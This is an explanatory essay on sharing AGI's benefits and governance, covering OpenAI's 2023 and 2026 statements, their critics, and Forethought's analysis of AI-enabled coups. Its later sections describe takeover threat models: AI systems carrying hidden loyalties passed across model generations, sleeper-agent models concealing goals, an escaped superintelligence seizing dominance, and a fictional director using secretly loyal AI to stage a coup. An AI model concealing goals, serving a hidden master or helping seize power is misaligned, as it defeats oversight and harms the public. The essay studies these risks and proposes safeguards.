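# Sharing the Control and Benefits of Artificial General Intelligence, and Public Scrutiny of Those Who Build It

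## What would be shared, and what a decisive advantage is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. People have worried from early on that whoever succeeds first might gain power that nobody else could match or resist. One response is that the winner should share the advantage and not use it to dominate. Another is that outsiders should examine AGI projects while they are under way, and that developers should consult the public on their largest decisions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, included both in a February 2023 statement, and companies, governments and researchers have since tried out parts of each.

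### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

There is no agreed definition of AGI. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, let each contributor choose one, and found that most definitions described a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above the human level, with some autonomy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher bar by comparing the system with the most competent humans. The difference matters in practice because an AI that can replace a typical office worker changes the economy, while one that can replace the best AI researchers may also change how fast AI advances.

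Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The book also defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead, in technology or in other things, large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". The definition covers only what the holder could do, so a state with such an advantage might conquer its neighbours, set up an elected world government, or leave everyone alone.

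The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, which makes it a useful test case. In the reading-group discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant thought the few early bombs might have been enough to dominate the world if the United States had replaced them quickly and used them without moral restraint. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that any small group would have found it hard to do the same.

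The holder could also be a company, a faction inside a government, or the AI system itself. Plans for sharing assume that people still control what they have built. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped control might take the dominant position its makers had wanted for themselves.

### How three months could become decisive

Leads in AI are short, usually a matter of months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI progress became fast enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this passage when describing the view that a temporary lead can become a lasting one. An intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI, might make progress that fast.

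Suppose that AI capability doubles every six months and that the leading developer is three months ahead of its rival. Three months is half the doubling time, so the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable. Now suppose that these systems become good enough at AI research to speed up the leader's progress tenfold. The leader's capability then doubles about every 18 days, while the rival continues at the old pace. In the table, the rival's starting capability is set to 1.

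| Time since the speed-up | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 4.5 | 1.1 | 4 times |
| 2 months | 14 | 1.3 | 11 times |
| 3 months | 45 | 1.4 | 32 times |

Over the three months, the leader gains five doublings and the rival gains half of one. The leader started half a doubling ahead, so it finishes five doublings ahead, a factor of 32. By then the rival has reached the level at which the leader's speed-up began. If the rival's progress now also accelerates tenfold, the factor stays at 32. The rival is still three months behind, but three months now bring as much progress as thirty months did before. In general, the final factor is the initial factor raised to the power of the speed-up, so it is very sensitive to both. A threefold speed-up would turn the same initial lead into a factor of only 2.8.

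This is an illustration with round figures, not a forecast, and no accepted scale of capability gives "twice as capable" a precise meaning. The result depends on how large the speed-up is, whether the rival can copy or steal the leader's work, and whether capability turns into power.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large the speed-up might be. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, are among the co-authors, as are staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper's model starts when AI does all the work of AI research. Better software then amounts to a larger or more able automated workforce, which finds further improvements, but improvements also become harder to find. The balance between these two effects is r, the ratio of λ (the returns to adding research labour) to β (the rate at which new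 ideas get harder to find). Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9.

Chan and colleagues take the averages (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) and assume that the first doubling lasts 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

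On these figures, the tenfold speed-up builds over a year and a half rather than overnight as in the worked example, which weakens the result but does not remove it. Chan and colleagues do not model a rival, but if one followed the same curve three months behind, its disadvantage would grow from a factor of about 1.6 to about 11 by the time the leader reached the tenfold pace. Their estimates are very uncertain, however. The 90% intervals for r extend below 1 in two of the three subfields, and the calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Full automation has not happened, but Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that its AI systems carried out on their own, with people supervising only in broad outline, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

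The example also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. In the real industry, staff change employers and take ideas with them. A rival able to reproduce every advance a month later would end up behind by a factor of about 3 instead of 32. A thief who took the leader's latest model could close the gap immediately, given the computing power to run it. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

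Power is the hardest link to quantify. Thirty-two times the research ability does not bring thirty-two times the soldiers or money. In the 2014 reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. Today's frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, start with far larger budgets, but their power would still depend on their starting size as well as on how much more productive they became.

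Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that a decisive military advantage would require a leap too rapid for other states to match and a way around their nuclear deterrents. Those states would also have to fail to interfere while the project was under way. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could provide a way around nuclear deterrents, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that even establishing a sufficient lead may be hard.

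### The frontier at the end of 2026

The lead in the worked example is close to the gap testers measure between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones. The margins among closed models are small. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The order depends on the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which compared recent models on professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law.

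Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are further back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identified the first day on which a public closed model reached each model's score. By this measure, on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag varies by subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

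These comparisons cover only released models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. Raschka cautions that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier, in private. Chan and colleagues note that the systems that matter for automating AI research are used inside companies first. The real gap between two developers could therefore be larger or smaller than the public one, and someone who watched only released products might miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

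### Benefits, access and governance

Sharing AGI can mean sharing the gains from it, the use of it, or the decisions about it. A developer could offer any one of these and withhold the rest.

A company could share the benefits of AGI without sharing access or control, for instance by paying every adult on Earth a dividend from its AGI profits while keeping the best model for its own staff and every decision for its own board. Benefits need not be cash. If an AI helped invent a cheap vaccine, people would benefit without using the AI.

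Sharing access alone is already common. Anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, but downloading it gives them no share of the profits of its maker, Moonshot, and no say in what Moonshot trains next. A subscriber to a closed model has even less control, because the company can alter the model or close the account. Even with widespread access, the developer keeps its advantage if the public has an older version while its own researchers have a much stronger one.

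Governance covers decisions about whether to train a larger model, who may use it, which uses to forbid and how to divide the gains. A regulator that could halt a training run would share in governance even if its officials owned no stock and never used the model. It also matters whether citizens share in governance, since several governments could run a project jointly while their citizens had no influence over it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence strong enough to give a state the upper hand abroad would give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain.

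Under any sharing scheme, someone with a decisive strategic advantage could stop the dividend, close the accounts and ignore the regulator. A promise to share would therefore be easiest to break when it mattered most, so other people need a way to enforce it before anyone has such an advantage. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that safeguards in general can take years to establish and would come too late if preparation began only once the capabilities had arrived.

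### Scrutiny, consultation and control

Enforcement requires that somebody outside the project knows what is happening inside it. External scrutiny means that people the developer does not employ, such as evaluators, auditors, regulators or journalists, can see what it is doing. Public consultation means that a developer or a government asks people for their views before it decides. Outsiders share in governance only when they have control, which means they can stop or change something.

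The policies that Chan and colleagues want governments to consider include forms of scrutiny, consultation and control. Companies would report standard measures of how far AI has automated their research to governments and third-party auditors. Independent assessors might also work inside some companies, which Chan and colleagues compare to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationing inspectors at power plants. Assessors who can only observe and report provide scrutiny. Chan and colleagues also mention "broader stakeholder input" as a possible condition for continuing development. Alone, this would be consultation, because a company could listen to everyone and then carry on as planned. Caps on how much capabilities may rise within a given period would be control, as would the power to pause particular research workloads in a data centre.

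Scrutiny, consultation and control do not always occur together. A journalist with leaked documents can scrutinise a company that has never consulted the public, but has no power to halt its work. A company can survey a million users about how its chatbot should behave without telling them anything about the model it is training next. A court might block the release of a system it understands only slightly. Scrutiny sometimes leads to control, as when customers leave or legislators act on an auditor's findings, but this requires someone with power to act.

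Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed control mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours, which would concentrate the advantage the mechanism was meant to restrain.

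## OpenAI's 2023 statement on preparing for AGI

In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman defined AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and set out three principles. OpenAI wanted AGI to help humanity flourish. It also wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared", and hoped to get through the "massive risks" by releasing weaker systems first and learning from them.

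Near the end of the statement, in a passage on the long term, Altman wrote that "the future of humanity should be determined by humanity" and that developers should tell the public about their progress. He called for "great scrutiny" of every AGI project and "public consultation for major decisions". He did not say who would scrutinise the projects, which decisions were major, or whether developers would have to follow the outcome of a consultation.

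Altman's reasons were mostly practical. He expected wide access to bring more research and benefits, "decentralized power" and ideas from more people. He thought gradual release would give people time to write regulations and work out what they wanted while the stakes were low. In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader quoted a footnote explaining why OpenAI wanted to inform the public. OpenAI had originally meant to release everything it made and now thought this was a mistake, but it still believed public understanding was the best way to make sure developers built what society wanted.

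Altman described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". He thought progress would probably continue from there, perhaps at the pace of the previous decade for a long time, and that an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly. He wrote that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could do grievous harm to the world, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too".

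### The argument in steps

The following argument is a rough reconstruction that puts Altman's claims in order and fills in the missing steps. He did not present them as a single argument.

1. Developers may succeed in building AGI. (Stated.)
2. AI will probably keep improving after the first AGI, perhaps very fast. (Stated.)
3. Someone could therefore gain a decisive lead in superintelligence. (Implied.)
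4. Whoever had that lead could do grievous harm to everyone else. (Stated only for autocratic regimes.)
5. Humanity should determine its own future. (Stated.)
6. People cannot determine their future if one party dominates them, or if they do not know what AGI developers are doing. (Implied.)
7. Whoever builds the first AGI should therefore share its benefits, access and governance (stated) and should not use it to dominate others (implied).
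8. Outsiders should also scrutinise every AGI project, and developers should consult the public on major decisions. (Stated.)

Altman forecast that AI will keep improving after the first AGI, and evidence can count for or against that forecast. He also made a moral judgement that the builder should not dominate others, which he supported only with the sentence about humanity determining its own future.

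The judgement does not follow from the forecast. Someone could accept the whole forecast and still conclude that the right people should get ahead and stay there, if they believed that a wise and kind ruler would run the world better than its present governments. The judgement also does not depend on the forecast. If AI stopped improving once the first AGI appeared, its owner could still run millions of copies, and using them to subjugate other people would still be wrong.

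The forecast does change how much self-interest supports sharing. Suppose three developers have equal chances of gaining a decisive lead, which is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the losers. Each can expect about 33. If an agreement to share would give each of them 40, because nobody wastes resources on fighting, all three should sign. Suppose one of them then pulls ahead and its chance of winning rises to a half. It can expect 50 from refusing, so it no longer has a selfish reason to share. If progress after the first AGI is steady and rivals stay close, the first builder may be overtaken, so it has good reason to want an agreement. If AGI speeds up its own development, the first builder's rivals may never catch up, and it would then have only the moral reason to share.

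The meaning of "humanity" is also unclear. It could mean people as opposed to machines, in which case a human dictator with an obedient AI would satisfy the principle. The call for shared governance suggests that Altman meant people in general. Even then, a majority of the world's population could decide the future of a minority, and the statement does not describe any protection for that minority.

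*All Watched Over* (2026), by an AI safety researcher who had recently discussed AGI with Altman, supplied some of the missing moral argument. It argues that no single government, company or well-behaved AI should be in charge. In its account, the United States did well for 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints or geniuses. It adds that people can't count on reaching a decentralised future by concentrating power first, since violent revolutions have often ended in authoritarian rule.

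*All Watched Over* responds to the objection that AI may be too dangerous to leave in many hands by pointing out that governments have often used threats, including real ones, to take away freedoms. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and the US National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance, but in hindsight the loss of liberty was not worth it. These examples support a general suspicion of emergency powers. They are weaker evidence about AI, because neither spies nor terrorists could have killed everyone, and a country that gives up too much liberty can sometimes recover it. The essay recommends investing in safeguards while testing both how large the risks are and how well the safeguards work.

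### Why only autocratic regimes?

A company or a democracy could also gain a decisive lead, and Altman did not explain why he left them out.

One possible reason is that an autocrat faces fewer checks at home, so one person or a small group would control an autocratic state's lead. This difference is real, but it might not last if, as Katzke and Futerman warn, superintelligence could overwhelm democratic checks. Elections also protect only those who can vote in them. If the United States used superintelligence to dominate Brazil, Brazilians would have had no vote in electing the president who ordered it.

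Altman also seems to have wanted democracies to lead in AI. In a later op-ed, *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, he called for stronger security at American AI companies so that "our coalition maintains the lead". A lead held by a coalition is less concentrated than one held by a single company or state, but the coalition would still have power over countries outside it.

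OpenAI was itself a company, and it may have thought its own structure dealt with the danger that companies posed. The 2023 statement describes a cap on shareholders' returns and a nonprofit with power over the business. Altman presented the cap as a way to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophic. He was therefore aware that a company could be dangerous, but he described the danger as greed leading to an accident. The statement does not mention the possibility that a company could make no mistakes and simply use its AI to rule.

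In a later blog post, Altman's example was still authoritarian governments, which Futurism quoted him as saying could use AI to "control their population through mass surveillance and loss of autonomy". By April 2026, Altman (2026) was warning in *Our principles* of "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence". He made a similar point in an August podcast interview, and added that people frightened of losing control of AI might hand control to a few in exchange for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in...*, took this as a veiled reference to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. If so, Altman found it easier to warn about powerful companies once he had another company in mind, though the warning also applies to OpenAI.

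### What OpenAI promised

The statement mixes plans, existing commitments and hopes. The table sorts them by subject and shows how firmly OpenAI put each one.

| Subject | What OpenAI would do or wanted | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release successively stronger systems, and change course if the harms begin to outweigh the gains | Plan, with no threshold |
| Users | Make it easy for users to change how the AI behaves, within very wide limits | Plan |
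| Public input | Run experiments in gathering outside views on those limits | Plan for the "shorter term" |
| Alignment | Use AI to help people evaluate and monitor more complex models | Plan |
| Audits | Submit to independent audits before releasing new systems | "Important", with details to follow in 2023 |
| Training | Get independent review before training future systems, and agree with other leading developers to limit growth in computing power | "At some point, it may be important" |
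| Standards | Have public standards for stopping a training run, releasing a model or withdrawing it | "Important", with nobody assigned to write them |
| Governments | Give major governments insight into large training runs | "Important", with no size given |
| Rivals | Help other organisations advance safety late in AGI development instead of racing them | Existing commitment in OpenAI's Charter |
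| Profits | Cap the returns that shareholders can earn | Existing rule |
| Nonprofit control | Let the nonprofit override profit interests, cancel obligations to shareholders and sponsor a large basic-income experiment | Existing power |

Only the item on audits came with a date. The table omits public consultation on major decisions because Altman wrote that there should be some, but OpenAI did not commit to holding any. The planned experiments in public input concerned the limits on how people may use AI, a much smaller matter than whether to train a more powerful system.

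### Soares on the draft

Before publishing the statement, Altman shared a draft with several people, including Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Soares went through it line by line. He fully supported sharing the benefits of AGI, but he thought sharing access and governance in the short term was reckless because he expected early AGIs to be capable of gaining a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. He compared equal access to having a nuclear bomb in every household. He thought access should become similar for everyone only after the most dangerous period was over. He also thought it was a bad idea to rely on a committee to avert the destruction of the world.

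Soares had mixed feelings about scrutiny as well. He agreed that nobody should try to control the world behind closed doors, but he would have accepted secret work on defensive technology, preferably by governments. He wanted the will of all humans to count in deciding where superintelligence takes the world, without committing to any particular voting scheme. He expected a poor result if everyone voted today for a style of government and an AGI then implemented the winner. The line about scrutiny and consultation made him uneasy because it invited applause but contained no proposal to assess.

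Altman's statement contains a partial reply to Soares on access. Society would agree on outer limits to what AI may do, and users would be free within them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a dangerous request or close an account, which nobody can do with a bomb that is already in someone's house. But the company can do this only because it has kept control of the model, so making this reply more effective means giving users less power.

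Soares also doubted that releasing weak systems would help much with a danger that allows only one attempt. A reader in the LessWrong discussion was more sympathetic to Altman and thought that if people could die because they cannot learn by trial and error in the usual way, it is not crazy to look for a way to make trial and error possible. Altman replied only through his edits. His draft had presented gradual release as a way to "avoid" scenarios with a single chance to get things right, and he changed the word to "minimize" in the published version. He also added a sentence calling for safety to progress faster relative to capability, but left the principle of sharing benefits, access and governance unchanged. Soares concluded that Altman had made room for other views without engaging with the arguments for them.

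### Alexander's oil company

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's statement to an imaginary one from ExxonMobil on climate change. The ExxonMobil statement is excellent. The company has consulted leading environmentalists and promises to do everything they recommend once climate change becomes a real threat. Until then, it will keep pumping oil. Alexander thought OpenAI was likewise promising to behave well at some indefinite future point while carrying on as usual.

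Alexander argued that weak chatbots speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. This was his answer to the obvious defence of OpenAI, that a weak chatbot, unlike a barrel of oil, does almost no harm. The forecast for superintelligence on Metaculus had moved from about 2043 to 2031, which left researchers eight years to learn how to control it instead of twenty. He also thought that Altman's case for gradual change was a case for going slower. A developer who wanted society to adapt would release one system, wait until people had adjusted to it, and then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4.

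Alexander then built three better arguments on OpenAI's behalf. The first is that a responsible developer should race ahead now so that it can later use its lead to slow down and study systems that are actually dangerous. The second is that if researchers find the efficient algorithms early, further progress will require ever larger computers. These are slow to build and hard to hide, so an AI slightly smarter than people could not suddenly become vastly smarter. The third is that faster progress now might bring an alarming but survivable accident several years before the worst dangers, in time for governments to react.

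He was sceptical of all three arguments. OpenAI's rivals had matched its language models within months, so racing had not produced a usable lead. The safety researchers he had spoken to already had plenty to study. And each argument relied on companies and governments behaving well later, when they would be more tempted not to. The first objection has held up well, as the margins among the best public models are still small at the end of 2026.

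Another footnote to the 2023 statement gives OpenAI's version of the computing argument. Many at the company thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because a new system would then have less spare computing power to exploit. One participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that Altman's later fundraising for chip manufacturing would increase the supply of computing power, and suspected that the argument was a rationalisation. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 to avoid speeding up the race.

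Alexander still welcomed the statement, because the public could hold OpenAI to it, but he wanted its promises to be more exact. OpenAI's Charter committed it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, typically when that project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander asked who would judge the odds, who would decide what counted as AGI, and which rivals would qualify as safety-conscious. Public consultation raises similar questions, because "major decisions" is also undefined.

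### Who appointed OpenAI?

A commentary in VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared Altman to a "wannabe biblical prophet" and rewrote parts of the statement in the style of the Book of Isaiah. Its author objected that OpenAI predicted an upheaval and presented itself as the saviour, although it was no longer open or a nonprofit and had reportedly just taken $10 billion from Microsoft. The linguist Emily Bender objected that the company's leaders "think they are positioned to decide what 'benefits all of humanity'". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw "delusions of grandeur", and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru compared the outlook to a cult's. The article's author added that nobody had agreed on what AGI was or how to tell whether it had arrived, and that talk of AGI drew attention away from bias, privacy and misinformation.

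The charge of delusion is hard to defend now that AI carries out research projects and exceeds people at a growing range of intellectual work, and planning for AGI in 2023 looks sensible in retrospect. Bender's question about who gets to decide still applies, and if anything it matters more when the technology is real. Altman's best answer is that he agreed, writing that the world's institutions should set the limits and that the public should have a say. But OpenAI chose the goal, and Altman ruled out one possible answer from the public in advance when he wrote that he did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever".

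### The June 2026 plan

In June 2026 OpenAI published a new plan by Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) kept the idea that power should be widely spread, and made explicit the rule against domination that Altman had left implicit in 2023. The plan opposed "power concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals", a list that includes OpenAI and democratic governments. Altman had been blunter in April, when he wrote on his blog that AGI had a "ring of power" dynamic. In a passage that PC Gamer quoted, he described the ring as "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'". His solution, as Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring".

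The 2023 statement called for leading developers to slow down together at critical moments. Altman and Pachocki now want an international organisation to coordinate global action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They describe this as a long-held belief, and OpenAI's leaders did propose an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in May 2023. The plan does not specify who would run the organisation or what would happen if a developer ignored it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* connected the proposal with the stock market listings that both companies were expected to make that year. The reporter read it as a warning that somebody else should take charge before shareholders' demands made restraint harder.

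The largest addition is a promise to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". Altman and Pachocki promise access but leave open whether people would own their AGI or rent it from OpenAI. They also want to build an automated AI researcher, and thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If OpenAI kept the automated researcher for itself, it could pull further ahead even after giving everyone a personal AGI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business decisions* raised a related problem with the principles Altman had published in April. It argued that OpenAI could concentrate on access for users, and so speak of decentralisation while remaining a central provider. The June plan partly meets this criticism, because Altman and Pachocki also want many companies, communities and countries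 to be able to build AI.

Soares's worry about nuclear bombs applies more strongly if the personal AGI is powerful. In *Altman blog on post-AGI world*, another LessWrong discussion, a reader argued that safeguards on individual requests would fail, since someone whose assistant refused to help destroy the world could use it to build another that would help. To this reader, all the arrangements that might keep such a world stable looked authoritarian. Altman and Pachocki rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and compare it with the seatbelts, traffic laws and driving licences that made cars acceptable. The comparison works for harms that society can survive and learn from. People improved road safety over decades of crashes, but they may not have decades to learn how to handle engineered pandemics.

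Much of the 2023 table has no counterpart in the new plan. Altman and Pachocki do not mention audits before release, independent review before training, government insight into large training runs, the profit cap or the nonprofit's power to override commercial interests. They write that "public oversight" matters, but they do not repeat the call for public consultation on major decisions. They also omit the commitment to stop competing with a safer rival, which Desmarais did not find in the April principles either.

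OpenAI's leaders returned to some of these ideas elsewhere, and leaving them out of a short document does not mean rejecting them. In the April principles, Altman wrote that OpenAI deserved "an enormous amount of scrutiny" and that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and not left to AI laboratories. In September, Pachocki (2026) went further in *An Alien Mind*, calling for safety standards that developers would have to meet before continuing, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. That would give outsiders control, which the 2023 statement had mentioned only as a hope about governance.

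OpenAI's lobbying has often conflicted with the statement. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* welcomed Altman's praise for the democratic process but noted that OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047, a bill to set safety standards for frontier developers, which the governor later vetoed.

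## The Forethought estimates of who could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, describes in detail how someone with a lead in AI could take control of a country. The lead alone would not be enough in a country that already has an army, courts and elections. The paper is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like military research, political strategy and hacking. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on such AI where it would once have needed many people.

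### Why rulers need other people

Even dictators today need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, so power is always spread out to some extent, even where the law gives all of it to one person. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

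The need for accomplices also makes a plot hard to hide. Suppose a coup needs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. A plot with 500 people would be as likely to stay secret only if each person had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of reporting it. These figures are only an illustration, because real officers watch each other before making up their minds.

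People could also lose power without any plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests because they could not run without human participation, and that this reason disappears as AI takes over the work. Forethought compares this to countries that live off natural resources, whose governments are often less accountable because they do not have to tax their citizens. Revenue from AI companies could have the same effect.

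Elections might continue throughout. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Hadshar described a future in which voters choose whoever offers them the best material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and people accept this because they are getting richer. The world is still far from such concentration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

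### Loyalty to one leader

An institution that replaces its staff with AI has to decide whose orders the AI will follow. Forethought expects many people to press for government and military systems to obey the law, so it does not expect blind obedience to the person in charge to be the default. But leaders will often want obedient AI, sometimes for innocent reasons, and they already have the authority to push for it.

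The right behaviour is also hard to define. A military AI should normally obey both the president and the law, but its designers might deploy it without deciding which takes priority. If the president and a court then disagreed about what was legal, the AI would have to follow one over the other. A government at war might deploy the AI before anyone had tested it on such cases.

Forethought worries most about armies, because competition between them will push them to automate. A plotter would not need a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening. Once in power, a ruler whose AI could do the strikers' work would have little to fear from a general strike and could replace even the coup's supporters.

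A president might be able to seize power without the army. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent's tax returns and permits checked for minor offences, without relying on officials who might delay the work, resign or call a journalist. Each step might be legal, so it would be hard to tell when a strong government had become an illegitimate one.

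### Hidden loyalties

AI could also appear to serve its users while secretly serving someone else. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to arrange this, although officials, employees or foreign spies might also try. Once AI does most of a company's research, few employees will see how the next model is made, and a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. An army that inspected the finished model might miss a loyalty introduced several generations earlier.

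Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", experimental models that conceal their real goals until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to slip a hidden loyalty into a leading model unnoticed. Detection methods will improve along with concealment methods. Auditors could still fall behind if the company's AI is much better than theirs, or if the company denies them access to the training data and the model's internals.

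### Exclusive access

If everyone had equally good AI, a small group would find it hard to take over a country, because others could use their AI to resist. But Forethought expects access to become less equal. Rising costs could leave fewer developers, an intelligence explosion could put one of them far ahead, and a government could merge those that remain into a national project.

Access could also narrow inside each developer. Companies have good reasons to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from the public and most of their own staff. But a chief executive or a president might demand an exemption and would be hard to refuse. Many researchers now need the best models to do their jobs, but if AI automated their work, companies would no longer need to employ them or give them access. Sensible restrictions could therefore leave the most dangerous capabilities with the people best placed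 to abuse them. Secrecy would make this worse, because outsiders might not know these capabilities existed.

The evidence on the number of developers is mixed. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag behind the leading models suggests that the field has not shrunk since then, at least among released models.

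A fictional example shows how the dangers could combine. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into one project under Dr. Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. His original motive, which many people would sympathise with, is fear that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons. On the advice of an AI that nobody else can consult, he orders his systems to make all their successors secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation has AI good enough to detect this. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House, and Reeves needs no human support.

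### The proposed safeguards

Forethought proposes rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to give more people the power to object. Here are the main proposals, each with the danger it mainly addresses.

| Safeguard | Who would adopt it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | Developers | Loyalty to one leader |
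| Divide command of military AI so that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup | Governments | Loyalty to one leader |
| Forbid the use of government AI for partisan ends | Governments | Loyalty to one leader |
| Let independent auditors examine models, training data and code | Developers | Hidden loyalties |
| Buy military AI from several independent suppliers | Governments | Hidden loyalties |
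| Secure models against insiders, including the chief executive | Developers | Hidden loyalties and exclusive access |
| Tell outsiders what internal models can do and who is using them | Developers | Exclusive access |
| Share powerful capabilities with several independent groups | Developers | Exclusive access |
| Oversee AI weapons research, and avoid merging all developers into one project | Governments | Exclusive access |

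Some of these safeguards depend on others. Buying from five suppliers does little to protect an army if all five used the same company's AI to design their products. A rule that AI must follow the law does not cover harmful acts that are legal. Forethought suspects that inserting a hidden loyalty might be legal, so it wants a separate rule against it.

The people whom the safeguards restrain would often be in charge of them. Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but still expects them to help. A government cannot rewrite a contract without the supplier's agreement, and people who already have access to a powerful system would resist losing it. Many potential rulers may also be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years creating the opportunity.

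Forethought also hopes for an early agreement, while nobody knows who will be able to seize power and even powerful people have reason to fear someone else's coup. This is a good argument for acting soon, but it gets weaker as one company or politician pulls ahead, for the same reason that a developer with a growing lead loses its selfish interest in sharing.

In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post that introduced Forethought's work, one reader warned that leaders might use fear of a coup as a pretext for installing their own allies to supervise AI companies. Another replied that nearly everyone would do better to prevent coups altogether, because very few people can win a contest for power and allies often fall out.

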